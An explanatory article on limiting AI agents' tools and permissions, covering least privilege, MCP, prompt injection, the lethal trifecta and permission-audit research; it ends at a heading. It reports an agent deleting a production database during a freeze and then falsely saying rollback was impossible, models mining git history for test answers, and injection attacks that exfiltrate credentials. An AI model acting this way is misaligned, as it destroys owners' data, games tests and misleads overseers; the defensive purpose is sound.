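# Removing Dangerous Tools and Excess Permissions from AI Agents and Their Sandboxes

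## What an AI agent can reach, and who grants it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and making tool calls, often many in a row. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. Without tools, a model only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes such a model suggesting a list of steps, which a person then carries out one at a time. Tools let the agent carry out the steps itself. How much harm it can do then depends on which tools it has, which credentials those tools use (the keys, tokens and passwords that prove a right of access), and what else it can reach in its environment. Removing dangerous tools and excess permissions limits what the agent can reach to what its task needs.

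In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live company database, including the data of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, and according to Tom's Hardware the agent had explicit instructions to make no more changes without permission.

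None of that stopped the commands. A freeze that exists only as an instruction is text that the model may or may not act on, whereas a database checks whether the connection has the right to delete. The deletion went through, so the agent's access must have allowed it. Afterwards the agent said it had "panicked" and told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The claim about the rollback was false, since Lemkin recovered the data manually, and the agent's explanation deserves about as little trust. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes, including better rollback and a planning-only mode. The change that affects access was an automatic separation between development databases and production databases, which live products run on. If the separation holds, an agent working on the development side cannot reach production data, whether or not it follows the freeze.

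The running example is a more ordinary job, in which a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and open a pull request (a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code). The agent holds seven grants.

| Grant | How the agent came to hold it |
|---|---|
| Read the repository (the project's code and its history) | The developer opened the project folder |
| Write to the repository | The developer connected a code-hosting account |
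| Run shell commands | The coding product turns this on by default |
| Use the network | Nobody restricted it |
| Use cloud credentials | The developer's last login left them on the machine |
| Publish packages | A token from an earlier release is still in the settings |
| Send email | The developer connected a mailbox for some other task |

The right-hand column is fictional, but it shows how an agent's access can build up. The agent in the example has access to a mailbox, although nobody decided that fixing a bug requires one.

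### One tool call, step by step

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in 2024 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The MCP documentation compares it to a USB-C port, one standard plug for many devices. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three parts. The host is the application that the person uses, here the coding product. The host runs clients, each of which connects to exactly one tool server. The tool server provides the tools and can be a program on the developer's own machine or a remote service.

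Suppose the fix is ready and the agent's next step is to open the pull request. Under the July 2026 revision of the standard, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays it out, the call goes roughly like this:

1. The client asks the code-hosting server which tools it offers. The server returns a name, a description and a list of expected inputs for each.
2. The host gives this list to the model together with the developer's request.
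3. The model produces a request that names a tool and fills in its inputs: this repository, this branch, this title. So far nothing has happened in the outside world.
4. The client sends the call to the server.
5. The server runs the function, and the code-hosting service creates the pull request. This is the effect.
6. The result travels back through the client to the model, which chooses the next step.

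Credentials enter at steps 4 and 5, so the model never needs to receive one. For a remote server, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) has the client obtain an access token, typically after the user approves, and attach it to every request. The token's scope is the set of actions it allows, such as reading files but not writing them. The server must reject any token issued for a different service, and it must not pass the client's token to the services behind it. It therefore needs its own credential for those services, which can be much broader than the client's token.

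Local servers instead take credentials from their environment, which in practice means the settings and files of the machine they run on. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that they may also have direct access to the user's system. An agent that can run shell commands on the same machine may be able to find those credentials and use them without going through the server, which even careful limits on the server's tools would not prevent.

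The path has several places where a check can sit:

- **The tool list.** A server may return only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so the model never receives the others as options.
- **The host.** It can show the pending call to a person, who can refuse it. Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always have this power, but the specification's word is "should", which is weaker than its "must".
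- **The server.** It must validate inputs and apply access controls. Authorization as a whole, though, is optional in MCP, so a server can comply with the standard and still ask callers for no token.
- **The service behind the server.** It checks the credential that arrives with the request.
- **The surroundings.** A sandbox, an isolated environment of which there are several kinds, limits which files, processes, secrets and network addresses a program can reach.

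These checks are not equally strong. Human approval works only if the person is paying attention. The service's own check sits next to the data, so it applies however the request arrives, including by a route nobody planned. A tool's label for its own behaviour is the weakest basis for a decision, and clients must treat such labels as untrusted unless they trust the server that supplied them.

### Permission, authority and things nobody meant to grant

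The table of seven grants lists permissions. A permission is an explicit grant to perform a kind of action on a kind of object. Authority is wider and covers everything an agent can bring about, directly or through other programs it can use. The distinction in this form comes from *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper by Miller and Shapiro, which illustrates it with two users. Alice has permission to read a system's password file, and Bob does not. But Bob can talk to Alice, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission.

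An agent's authority therefore depends on the behaviour of the programs it can act through, as well as on its list of permissions. Miller and Shapiro point out that the permissions alone still give a safe upper bound, if we assume that every program along the way passes on whatever it can. Knowing how some of those programs really behave gives a tighter bound. In the running example, suppose the project automatically tests every change to the repository on a machine that holds its own secrets. The agent only has permission to write to the repository, but its authority includes getting code to run on the test machine, and perhaps reading those secrets.

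Some of an agent's affordances, meaning the things in its surroundings that let it act on the world, were never deliberately provided. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude models that, while taking a coding test, searched the git history (the stored record of past changes to the code) for the answers. Access to the code was presumably deliberate, but probably nobody setting the test had thought of the history as a source of answers. Similarly, the cloud credentials in the running example are on the machine because of something the developer did last week, for reasons unrelated to the agent.

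### Least privilege, and how ordinary computers depart from it

The standard answer to all this is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles for protecting stored data that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

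Two of the other principles matter nearly as much for agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means starting with no access and justifying each permission granted. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. Someone will complain if a list of permitted things leaves out something they need, but normal use may never reveal a gap in a list of forbidden things. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Remembered approvals are also risky to rely on when a tool can change after the user approved it.

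Miller and Shapiro noted that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and they thought the difference enormous. Least authority is the useful meaning for agents, because an agent whose only permission is to send messages to another, unrestricted agent may still have a great deal of authority through that agent.

Ordinary operating systems make either reading hard to apply because they rely on what security researchers call ambient authority. A program only has to name an object, and the system grants access based on who is running the program. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that each copy one file to another. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program two file names, and because a user might name any file, `cp` has to run with all of that user's access to the file system. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files first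 and passes only those to `cat`. Today `cat` also runs with the user's full access, but the copy would still work if it had access only to those two files.

Most software works the first way. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces this to systems that attach a list of authorized users to each resource. Such lists are manageable only if the names on them are fairly stable, so in practice they name user accounts, not individual running programs. The operating system therefore can't distinguish a coding agent from the developer who started it from a terminal, which is why the agent's grants included the cloud credentials and the publishing token.

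Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* gave a related failure its name. A company that rented out computer time let its compiler, a program that translates source code, write any file in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for optional debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

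Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the company, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. He also observed that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler an extra permission. In the same way, a tool that was safe when reviewed can become unsafe when someone widens its access.

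Model Context Protocol guidance treats the confused deputy as a risk for servers that connect many clients to an outside service under one shared identity. The agent is arguably a worse case than the server, because it holds the developer's authority while it reads bug reports, web pages and other people's code, all of which arrive as text in the same context as the developer's request. Text that the agent reads and mistakes for instructions it should follow is called prompt injection. Hardy could, in principle, fix the compiler by having the user hand over the right to write one particular file along with its name. There is no equally clean way to mark each sentence in a model's context with the authority of whoever wrote it, which is a reason to keep the agent's authority small.

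### Likelihood and blast radius

Anthropic sorts the risks from agents into three categories. The first is user misuse, in which a person directs the agent to do something harmful, either maliciously or carelessly, such as by having it run a destructive command without understanding it. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Better models make fewer obvious errors, but they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The third is outside attackers, who use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

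Some real cases fall into more than one category. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with a prompt that looked like routine setup. One of the steps was to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from an attacker, but an innocent user delivered it and Claude did what the user appeared to ask, so a defence based on the user's intent would have had little to detect. Either blocking access to the credentials file or blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft.

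The main argument for limiting an agent's access is that a credential absent from its environment cannot leak from there, whatever causes the failure. Training, monitoring and user education each address only some causes.

Anthropic also splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. If *p* is the probability of a failure over some period and *B* is the blast radius, the expected damage is at most *p* × *B*, because no failure can do more damage than *B*. Better models and safeguards lower *p*. On one test of resistance to prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. These rates are low, but *p* is still above zero and grows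 with exposure.

Meanwhile, *B* has been rising, largely because people choose to raise it. A year before it published its account, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. It now grants such access routinely and reports that this makes its developers more productive. An agent in a sealed container with no files or accounts has a tiny blast radius, but it cannot do much work.

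Removing access also does not prevent the harm an agent can do with the access it keeps. If the bug-fixing agent loses the cloud credentials, the publishing token and the mailbox, the worst case no longer includes an emptied cloud account, a tampered package installed on strangers' computers or email sent in the developer's name. The agent can still write a bad patch, which a reviewer can reject. It also still has a shell and an open network connection, which together may let it reach things not listed in the table.

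## Finding the tools and permissions that could cause serious harm

The table of seven grants is a partial inventory that leaves out whatever the agent can reach through the shell and the open network connection. A search for dangerous access has to cover that too, so it should start inside the agent's environment rather than on the tool settings page.

### Listing and rating what is there

The list needs four kinds of entry:

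- tools, meaning whatever each tool server returns when the client asks, plus anything the coding product adds itself, such as a shell or a browser
- credentials, including keys in files and settings, saved logins and old tokens, each with its scope
- mounts, the folders of the host machine that also appear inside the agent's sandbox, and whether the agent can write to them
- services, meaning the addresses that accept a connection from the agent, along with anything those services can reach on its behalf

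OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends an inventory that lists an owner and an expected effect for each capability. It also warns that approving a familiar service is different from approving every action the service offers. Searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the company and administering the ticket system carry different risks, so a single entry for "ticket system" is too broad to rate.

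The next step is to write down the worst effect of each entry. OpenAI calls this the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. When the bug-fixing agent opens a pull request, a colleague still has to approve it, so the maximum completed effect is a bad proposal. The publishing token lets the agent release software to the public without anyone's approval, so its maximum completed effect is a tampered release.

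An independent decision only limits the step it applies to. In one of the guide's examples, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. The approval doesn't limit what the agent reads, and the data could still leave by another route. In a second example, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing also means signing a contract. Someone who recorded the worst effect as "makes a payment below the limit" would have missed the contract.

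The last step is to rate each effect by its severity, how reversible it is, and how many people and systems it affects. The ratings below are illustrative. A minor effect scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 3, with a point added if the effect is hard to reverse and also spreads beyond the project. Each row assumes that the grant works and that the agent has no other grants.

| Grant | Worst effect on its own | Severity | Reversible? | Who it affects | Rating (illustrative) |
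|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | The agent takes in private code and any instructions planted in it | Minor | Nothing to reverse | Nobody yet | 1 |
| Write to the repository | Harmful changes that await review | Moderate | Yes, from the history | The project | 2 |
| Run shell commands | Lost or corrupted files on one machine | Moderate | Only from backups | The developer | 2 |
| Use the network | The agent reads a page with planted instructions | Minor | Nothing to reverse | Nobody yet | 1 |
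| Use cloud credentials | Loss of company data, or a large bill for rented machines | Serious | Partly | The company and its customers | 4 |
| Publish packages | A tampered release on strangers' computers | Serious | No | Anyone who installs it | 4 |
| Send email | A false message in the developer's name | Minor | No | Any recipient | 2 |

Someone else could reasonably give the shell a 3, and writing to the repository should score higher than 2 if the project tests changes on a machine that holds secrets.

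### Affordances that deserve the most attention

Some tools and permissions matter mainly because they lead to others. Running code is the clearest case, since a shell lets the agent do whatever the installed programs can do. Egress, the network traffic leaving a sandbox, can carry data to any destination the network allows. A secret often works from anywhere, so a thief may be able to use a leaked key long after the agent's session has ended. An agent that can rent computing power can run up a large bill, and it can also run programs outside the sandbox its owner set up.

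If an agent can change its own permissions, every other rating is provisional, because the agent can remove the limits that rating depends on. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a less obvious version called gatekeeping. An agent may be unable to read sensitive data but have the authority to approve someone else's access to it. Reviewers may miss this if they check only what each agent can open.

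Other tools and permissions matter because their effects are hard to undo. These include spending money and publishing software, since withdrawing a bad release doesn't remove it from computers that have already installed it. Control of physical equipment may be the extreme case, because a robot arm can injure someone as soon as it receives a command, and a rollback can't undo the injury. Reading data can also belong in this group, since disclosure cannot always be undone even when nothing in the system has changed, as OpenAI points out.

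### Why a tool's description is not enough

Copying the tools' descriptions into the inventory is quick but unreliable. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that a description in MCP is free text, which the protocol does not validate. A description can be wrong through carelessness as well as malice. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as only writing content to a file. Its code also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service, which nobody could learn from the description. This hardly matters for an open-source project, but it may be a leak if the tool handles a company's private code.

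#### Scanning code and descriptions

An alternative is to scan for signs of risky behaviour automatically. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) introduced mcp-sec-audit, a scanner that maps its findings to capability categories such as running commands, writing files and making outbound connections. Its rulebook lists the words and code patterns that point to each category, with a severity weight.

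The scanner's static analysis searches Python code and tool descriptions for the patterns without running the code. Its dynamic analysis starts the server in an isolated container, sends hostile inputs to its tools and records which commands, files and connections the server uses. The scanner then combines the findings into a weighted risk score out of 100 and suggests restrictions, such as making a folder read-only.

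On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the static half flagged the two written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it cannot yet analyse. It gave those seven a score of zero, which a reader could mistake for a clean result. The dynamic half flagged all nine.

A second test used MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions. The scanner detected 367 of 491 samples (74.7%). The other 124 contained no explicit sign of a capability for it to match. It rated 92.3% of the samples as low risk, although they all came from an attack benchmark.

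None of the experiments included harmless servers, so they don't measure how often the scanner raises false alarms. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard accept that pattern matching will flag innocent code and miss disguised code. The dynamic scores also seem to distinguish poorly between flaws. Five of the JavaScript servers scored exactly 60.7, with flaws as different as outdated packages and a misleading name, so the score may mostly reflect something the servers have in common. None of the categories reported for MCPTox covers spending money, renting computers or moving equipment. A payment tool would presumably show up as an outbound connection, and a person would have to notice what the connection was for.

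#### Checking file access on thousands of servers

In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied file access alone, across a much larger collection. They catalogued 21,097 MCP servers from nine registries and built a system called MCP-FSD to examine them. Of the 4,806 servers that reached its first screening, 787 (16.4%) showed signs of file access even though they were categorized as something else, such as memory or software development. Those 787 were more than a third of the 2,131 servers that showed any sign of file access.

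Huang, Tang and colleagues treat the mismatch as a coarse signal of where to look, and it doesn't establish that the 787 servers conceal anything. A language model assigned both the categories and the signs of file access, and nobody has measured how accurate it was at this stage. A mismatch can also have a good explanation, such as a memory server saving its notes to a file.

Their test of individual tools is much stricter. Let B be the set of file reads and writes that a tool's name, description, expected inputs and configuration justify. Let Reach be everything the tool could touch if an attacker influenced its inputs. The tool exceeds its declared job when Reach contains at least one access that is not in B. MCP-FSD estimates B, with some help from a language model, and puts a fake credential outside it. A tool counts as a confirmed case of disclosure if three things happen:

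1. Without a sandbox, a hostile call returns the fake credential.
2. Inside a sandbox that enforces B, an ordinary call still works.
3. Inside the same sandbox, the hostile call no longer returns the credential.

The tests confirmed 150 cases. They recovered the exact text of the fake credential in 136 of them and relied on related evidence, such as changed files, in the other 14. One case was in Anthropic's published Git server. Its tool for adding files to the next commit accepted files from outside the repository, and a second tool for displaying pending changes then returned their contents. A developer who approved the first call would have had no reason to think it could expose a private key. The fix made the first tool reject files from outside the repository. In a related flaw, another tool could create repositories in any folder the server could write to, and the fix removed that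 tool.

On 300 hand-labelled tools, the classifier that compares a tool with its declared purpose raised one false alarm and missed six. The classifier that looks for file checks an attacker could defeat raised seven false alarms and missed one among 297 labelled findings. These are good results, but the accuracy of the estimate of B is unknown. MCP-FSD flags legitimate access if B is too narrow and misses violations if it is too wide. The tests look mainly for file contents in the server's reply, so they could miss a tool that silently overwrites something. They also do not search systematically for harmful chains of tools.

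#### Skills that do more than the user asked

Agents also pick up abilities from skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that users install for a particular kind of work. One skill, "deep-work", tracks and charts periods of concentrated work. It also instructs the agent to send its report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and the user's command history. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) uses this skill to show why an action has to be judged against the user's request. Sending the report is fine if the user asked for that, but excessive if they only wanted to see a chart.

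SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts and flags those that look out of place. It then writes requests that should trigger each flagged action and runs the skill with and without that action. A language model judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the task still succeeded without it. A sensitive action counts as over-privileged if the request did not authorize it or the task did not need it.

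SkillScope flagged 8,328 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces for at least one suspicious action and confirmed 6,590 of them, just under 10% of the total. In about 77% of the confirmed skills, the problem was only in the written instructions, so a scanner that reads only code would have missed it.

SkillScope missed five of the 100 over-privileged skills in a labelled test set and wrongly flagged six of the 100 harmless ones. The replay accounts for much of this accuracy, because only 68.5% of the actions that the first stage picked out on this set were really over-privileged. The researchers also checked by hand 300 of the skills flagged in the marketplaces and estimated that about 94% of such verdicts were right. They didn't check the other 61,000 or so skills, which weren't flagged, so the number of misses among them is unknown.

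SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action runs only when the request calls for it. On the labelled set, this cut the cases of excess from 472 to 54 (88.56%). Some cases remained because the new restriction was a written instruction, and the agent overlooked it among other instructions.

### Working out a tool's effects from its code

Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, propose giving the client something more reliable than a description. They first use static analysis, which examines a program without running it and considers every way it could run. They look for calls that write files, open network connections or otherwise affect the outside world, and produce a short summary called a synopsis. For the file-writing tool with the hidden metrics, the synopsis shows that the content can flow to both a file and the network. Before each tool call, the client compares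 the synopsis with a policy for the current request and can refuse the call.

A synopsis alone is too coarse. It can establish that a tool writes files, but the call usually specifies where, so the analysis has to assume that the tool might write anywhere. A client that allows writes only in the project folder would then have to reject even harmless writes. The proposal therefore has tool developers put a small sandbox around each effect in the code to check the actual file or address when the call runs. A second pass of the analysis verifies that the developers did this everywhere and that nothing in the code can change the sandbox's settings.

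The Brown researchers tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a version the user wanted and one with an unwanted effect. In the first, the agent saved a key and edited a settings file, but in the unwanted version it guessed the wrong folder. In the second, a tool with hidden metrics handled private code. In the third, the agent published a repository that might contain a key.

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
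|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six recorded sessions can illustrate the idea but cannot establish an error rate. The prototype also relied on having a correct policy for each request, and writing that policy may well be the hardest part. It works on tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make the analysis easier. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms for Python and JavaScript, which many tool servers use. The analysis also stops at shell commands, databases and web services, because the code behind them is elsewhere. A remote server would also need to prove that it is running the analyzed code.

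### Harm that appears only when permissions combine

In the publishing scenario, the harm comes from combining two tools that each work as intended. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and later asks it to publish the whole project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project makes the key public. Adam and colleagues saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. The same two tool calls would have been fine if the file had held only harmless settings, so banning either tool would also stop legitimate work.

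Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. Seven grants make 21 pairs, and 40 tools make 780, not counting groups of three. It is more practical to sort capabilities into a few types and forbid certain combinations of those types.

The best-known rule of this kind comes from the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, a prompt injection can make it fetch the private data and send it out. Almost any outside connection is enough to send the data, even a request to load an image.

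A single tool can have all three properties. Willison cites GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. The properties can also be spread across several tools. In a 2025 attack that Willison tags "lethal-trifecta", the security company PromptArmor showed that a web page with hidden instructions could make Google's coding product Antigravity collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them to a hostile site through a browser. Willison argues that users who combine tools themselves have to avoid this combination, because each vendor sees only its own part.

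Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three for a job should not work autonomously and must be supervised by a person or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an assistant that reads and answers email, since a spam message could contain instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The designer can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The designer can also restrict C by having a person approve each draft or by allowing replies only to trusted recipients. An agent may also switch which two it has partway through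 a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently give up outside communication before it opens internal systems.

Property C is broader than Willison's outward channel because it also includes changing things, but the rule still allows A and C together. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that this pair can do harm without any private data, though he conceded that an exception for it would make the rule less simple.

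A larger gap is that the rule does not cover harm that occurs without an attacker. Private data and an outward channel determine how bad a leak can be, while untrusted content mainly makes a leak more likely. The agent that published the key had read no hostile text, so an agent with only B and C could make the same mistake. Replit's agent had access to a database and permission to change it, and the published accounts of the deletion mention no attack. Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and should supplement least privilege.

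The rule also flags many useful agents. The bug-fixing agent reads bug reports from strangers, works on private code and opens pull requests, so it has all three properties even without the mailbox. Neither Willison nor Meta reports how often their rule flags a safe agent or misses a dangerous one.

### Calculating combined reach across several agents

Access can also combine across agents, when one of them writes something that another reads. Parisel proposes a way to calculate this from a company's permissions before any agent runs, under the name "least autonomy". The method arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and individual files and systems at the bottom. It then measures the distance between two actions, *a* and *b*:

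`d(a, b) = F / 2^(2D + 1)`

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, taken from the more sensitive of the two resources. Two actions on the same resource have distance zero. Parisel calls this distance a "compositional blast radius", but it measures how far apart two actions are in the organization, not the damage they could do.

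In Parisel's worked example, finance and engineering both belong to operations, which is one level below the top. With F at 1.75, the distance between a finance resource and an engineering resource is 1.75/8, or about 0.22. Finance and legal share only the company as a whole, so the distance between their resources is 1.75/2, or about 0.88.

The next step is a map of which agents can influence which others. One agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The link goes on the map if the largest distance between the relevant actions of the two agents reaches a threshold that the company has chosen. Each agent then counts as able to do whatever it can do itself, plus whatever every agent it can influence can do, directly or through intermediaries. A design passes if it meets three conditions:

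1. No agent's combined actions lie further apart than a set limit.
2. Someone has explicitly approved every link on the map.
3. No chain of influence connects areas that the company wants to keep separate, or connects an agent that controls an approval with an agent whose access depends on it.

In the example, the limit is 0.5. The first agent writes audit evidence and reads legal records, which are 0.88 apart, so it fails on its own. The second handles wire transfers and writes to a queue of signing authorizations. The third reads that queue and can open the manifest for a software release. The second and third agents are each within the limit, at about 0.22, but the queue can authorize access to the manifest, so together they fail the third condition, which a reviewer checking one agent at a time could easily miss.

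The calculation raises false alarms by design, because it assumes that an agent can use everything its influence reaches, even where no real sequence of steps would get it there. It can also miss serious harm. Reading a database and deleting it are actions on the same resource, so the distance between them is zero, and an agent with the access that Replit's had could pass the distance test. The sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity, but not financial loss or physical safety. Parisel offers the example as an illustration and has not tested the method on a real company, so the method's error rates are unknown. A company using it also has to build the tree, labels and list of approvals by hand, and repeat the calculation whenever permissions, resources or approvals change.

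### The seven grants in pairs

A table is enough for a single agent with seven grants. The ratings below are again illustrative and use the same scale. The diagonal repeats each grant's individual rating. Each pair gets the higher of its two individual ratings, which is raised only if the grants together allow something worse than either does alone. Raised ratings are in bold.

| | Read | Write | Shell | Network | Cloud | Publish | Email |
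|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 | 2 | 2 | **3** | 4 | 4 | **3** |
| Write | | 2 | **3** | 2 | 4 | 4 | **3** |
| Shell | | | 2 | **4** | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| Network | | | | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cloud | | | | | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Publish | | | | | | 4 | 4 |
| Email | | | | | | | 2 |

Reading the repository and using the network each score 1 alone, but together they let the agent send private code outside the company. It could also send the code by email. Combining the shell with the network is worse, because the shell can read any file the developer can, including keys. OpenAI names this pair as one that can bypass higher-level controls. With the shell and write access, the agent might find the stored login for the code-hosting account and use everything it permits, possibly including the developer's other projects. Write access and email also score higher together, because a colleague's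 review keeps bad changes out of the main code, and an email in the developer's name might persuade the colleague to approve one.

The table rates only the worst effect, not its likelihood, and omits combinations of three or more grants. It still gives an order for reviewing them. The cloud credentials and the publishing token each score 4 regardless of what accompanies them. With those two and the mailbox removed, the combination of shell and network access would still score 4. Closing the network connection as well would lower the highest remaining rating to 3.

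## Working out the smallest set of permissions a task needs

Rating a grant shows how dangerous it is, but not whether the task needs it. The bug-fixing agent could do harm with either the cloud credentials or write access to the repository, but of the two, it needs only write access to fix the bug.

Finding the smallest set is an optimization problem. Let *G* be the set of grants the agent holds and *S* any subset of it. Let *P(S)* be the probability that the task succeeds when the agent has only the grants in *S*, and let *R(S)* be the risk of holding them. The owner then wants to:

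`minimize R(S) over all S ⊆ G, subject to P(S) ≥ 1 − ε`

Here ε is the failure rate the owner will tolerate. It should be above zero, because a language model's output varies from run to run and even an agent with full access fails some tasks. The simplest choice for *R* is the sum of the weights assigned to each grant. Another option is the worst rating of any pair in *S*.

### The bug fix, solved by hand

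Each grant's weight is its individual rating from the previous section, and the weights total 16. The task succeeds if the agent sees the project's tests pass and opens a pull request with the fix. This example assumes that the code-hosting server opens the pull request over its own connection, so the agent doesn't need the open network for that, and that the project's test machine posts its results on a separate website. The table shows what happens if the developer removes one grant and leaves the other six.

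| Grant removed | Weight (illustrative) | Does the task still succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | 1 | No, the agent cannot see the code |
| Write to the repository | 2 | No, the agent cannot submit the fix |
| Run shell commands | 2 | Yes, the test machine runs the tests and the agent reads the results online |
| Use the network | 1 | Yes, the agent runs the tests itself |
| Use cloud credentials | 4 | Yes, the fix does not involve the cloud account |
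| Publish packages | 4 | Yes, the fix is not a release |
| Send email | 2 | Yes, nobody needs an email about it |

Five of the seven removals are harmless individually, but the developer can't make all five at once. The agent needs either the shell or the network to see the test results, so each looks unnecessary as long as the other is there.

The developer therefore has to remove grants cumulatively, checking after each removal that the task still works. Suppose the developer first removes the cloud credentials, publishing token, mailbox and shell. The network then has to stay, leaving the agent with read, write and network access, for a total weight of 4. Removing the network before the shell instead leaves read, write and shell access, for a total weight of 5. The task succeeds with 24 of the 128 possible combinations, but only in these two would removing any one grant make it fail.

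The set with the network is less risky if risk is the sum of the weights, but the two sets tie at 3 if risk is the weight of the worst pair. The arithmetic can't determine which set is worse. One lets the agent send private code out of the company, and the other might let it reach the developer's other projects.

Real permission systems have the same ambiguity. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the operations each permission allows. About 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, had no single smallest grant. Two or more grants were sufficient, and none allowed only a subset of what another allowed. On Google's services, the figure was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates describe the permission systems, not the work people give to agents.

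One of Xu's examples is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of two permissions is enough. One allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, and the other allows 565, 61 of which change something. The better choice depends on whether the owner worries more about what the agent can reach or what it can alter. Microsoft's four-level privilege scale often doesn't help, because it puts most such pairs on Graph at the same level. In one case, a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that each offer an operation) has the same level as one that reaches 11.

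### Why real agents make this harder

The hand calculation assumed that the developer knew the task in advance and could check every combination of tools. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token. The token gives it roughly 40 tools that work on every repository the user can access, and 16 of them can make changes. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. The user might next ask it to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and then to work on a different repository. No fixed set of tools closely fits all these requests, and 40 tools have more than a trillion combinations.

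Tasks also arrive in ordinary language. "Tidy up the old branches" does not say which branches are old or whether the agent may delete them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that working out permissions from a request's wording can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than the user intended. Choosing the right tools is also not enough, because a request to email one colleague does not justify permission to email everyone.

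Some needs emerge only after the agent has started, such as when a bug turns out to be in a library in another repository. Xu found little sign that granting permissions step by step causes excess access to accumulate. In about 99% of 23,448 simulated workflows on Google's services, taking the narrowest sufficient permission at each step led to the same final access as planning the whole workflow in advance. However, Google's permissions are unusually fine-grained, and Xu could not run the same test on the Microsoft data.

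### How much access goes unused

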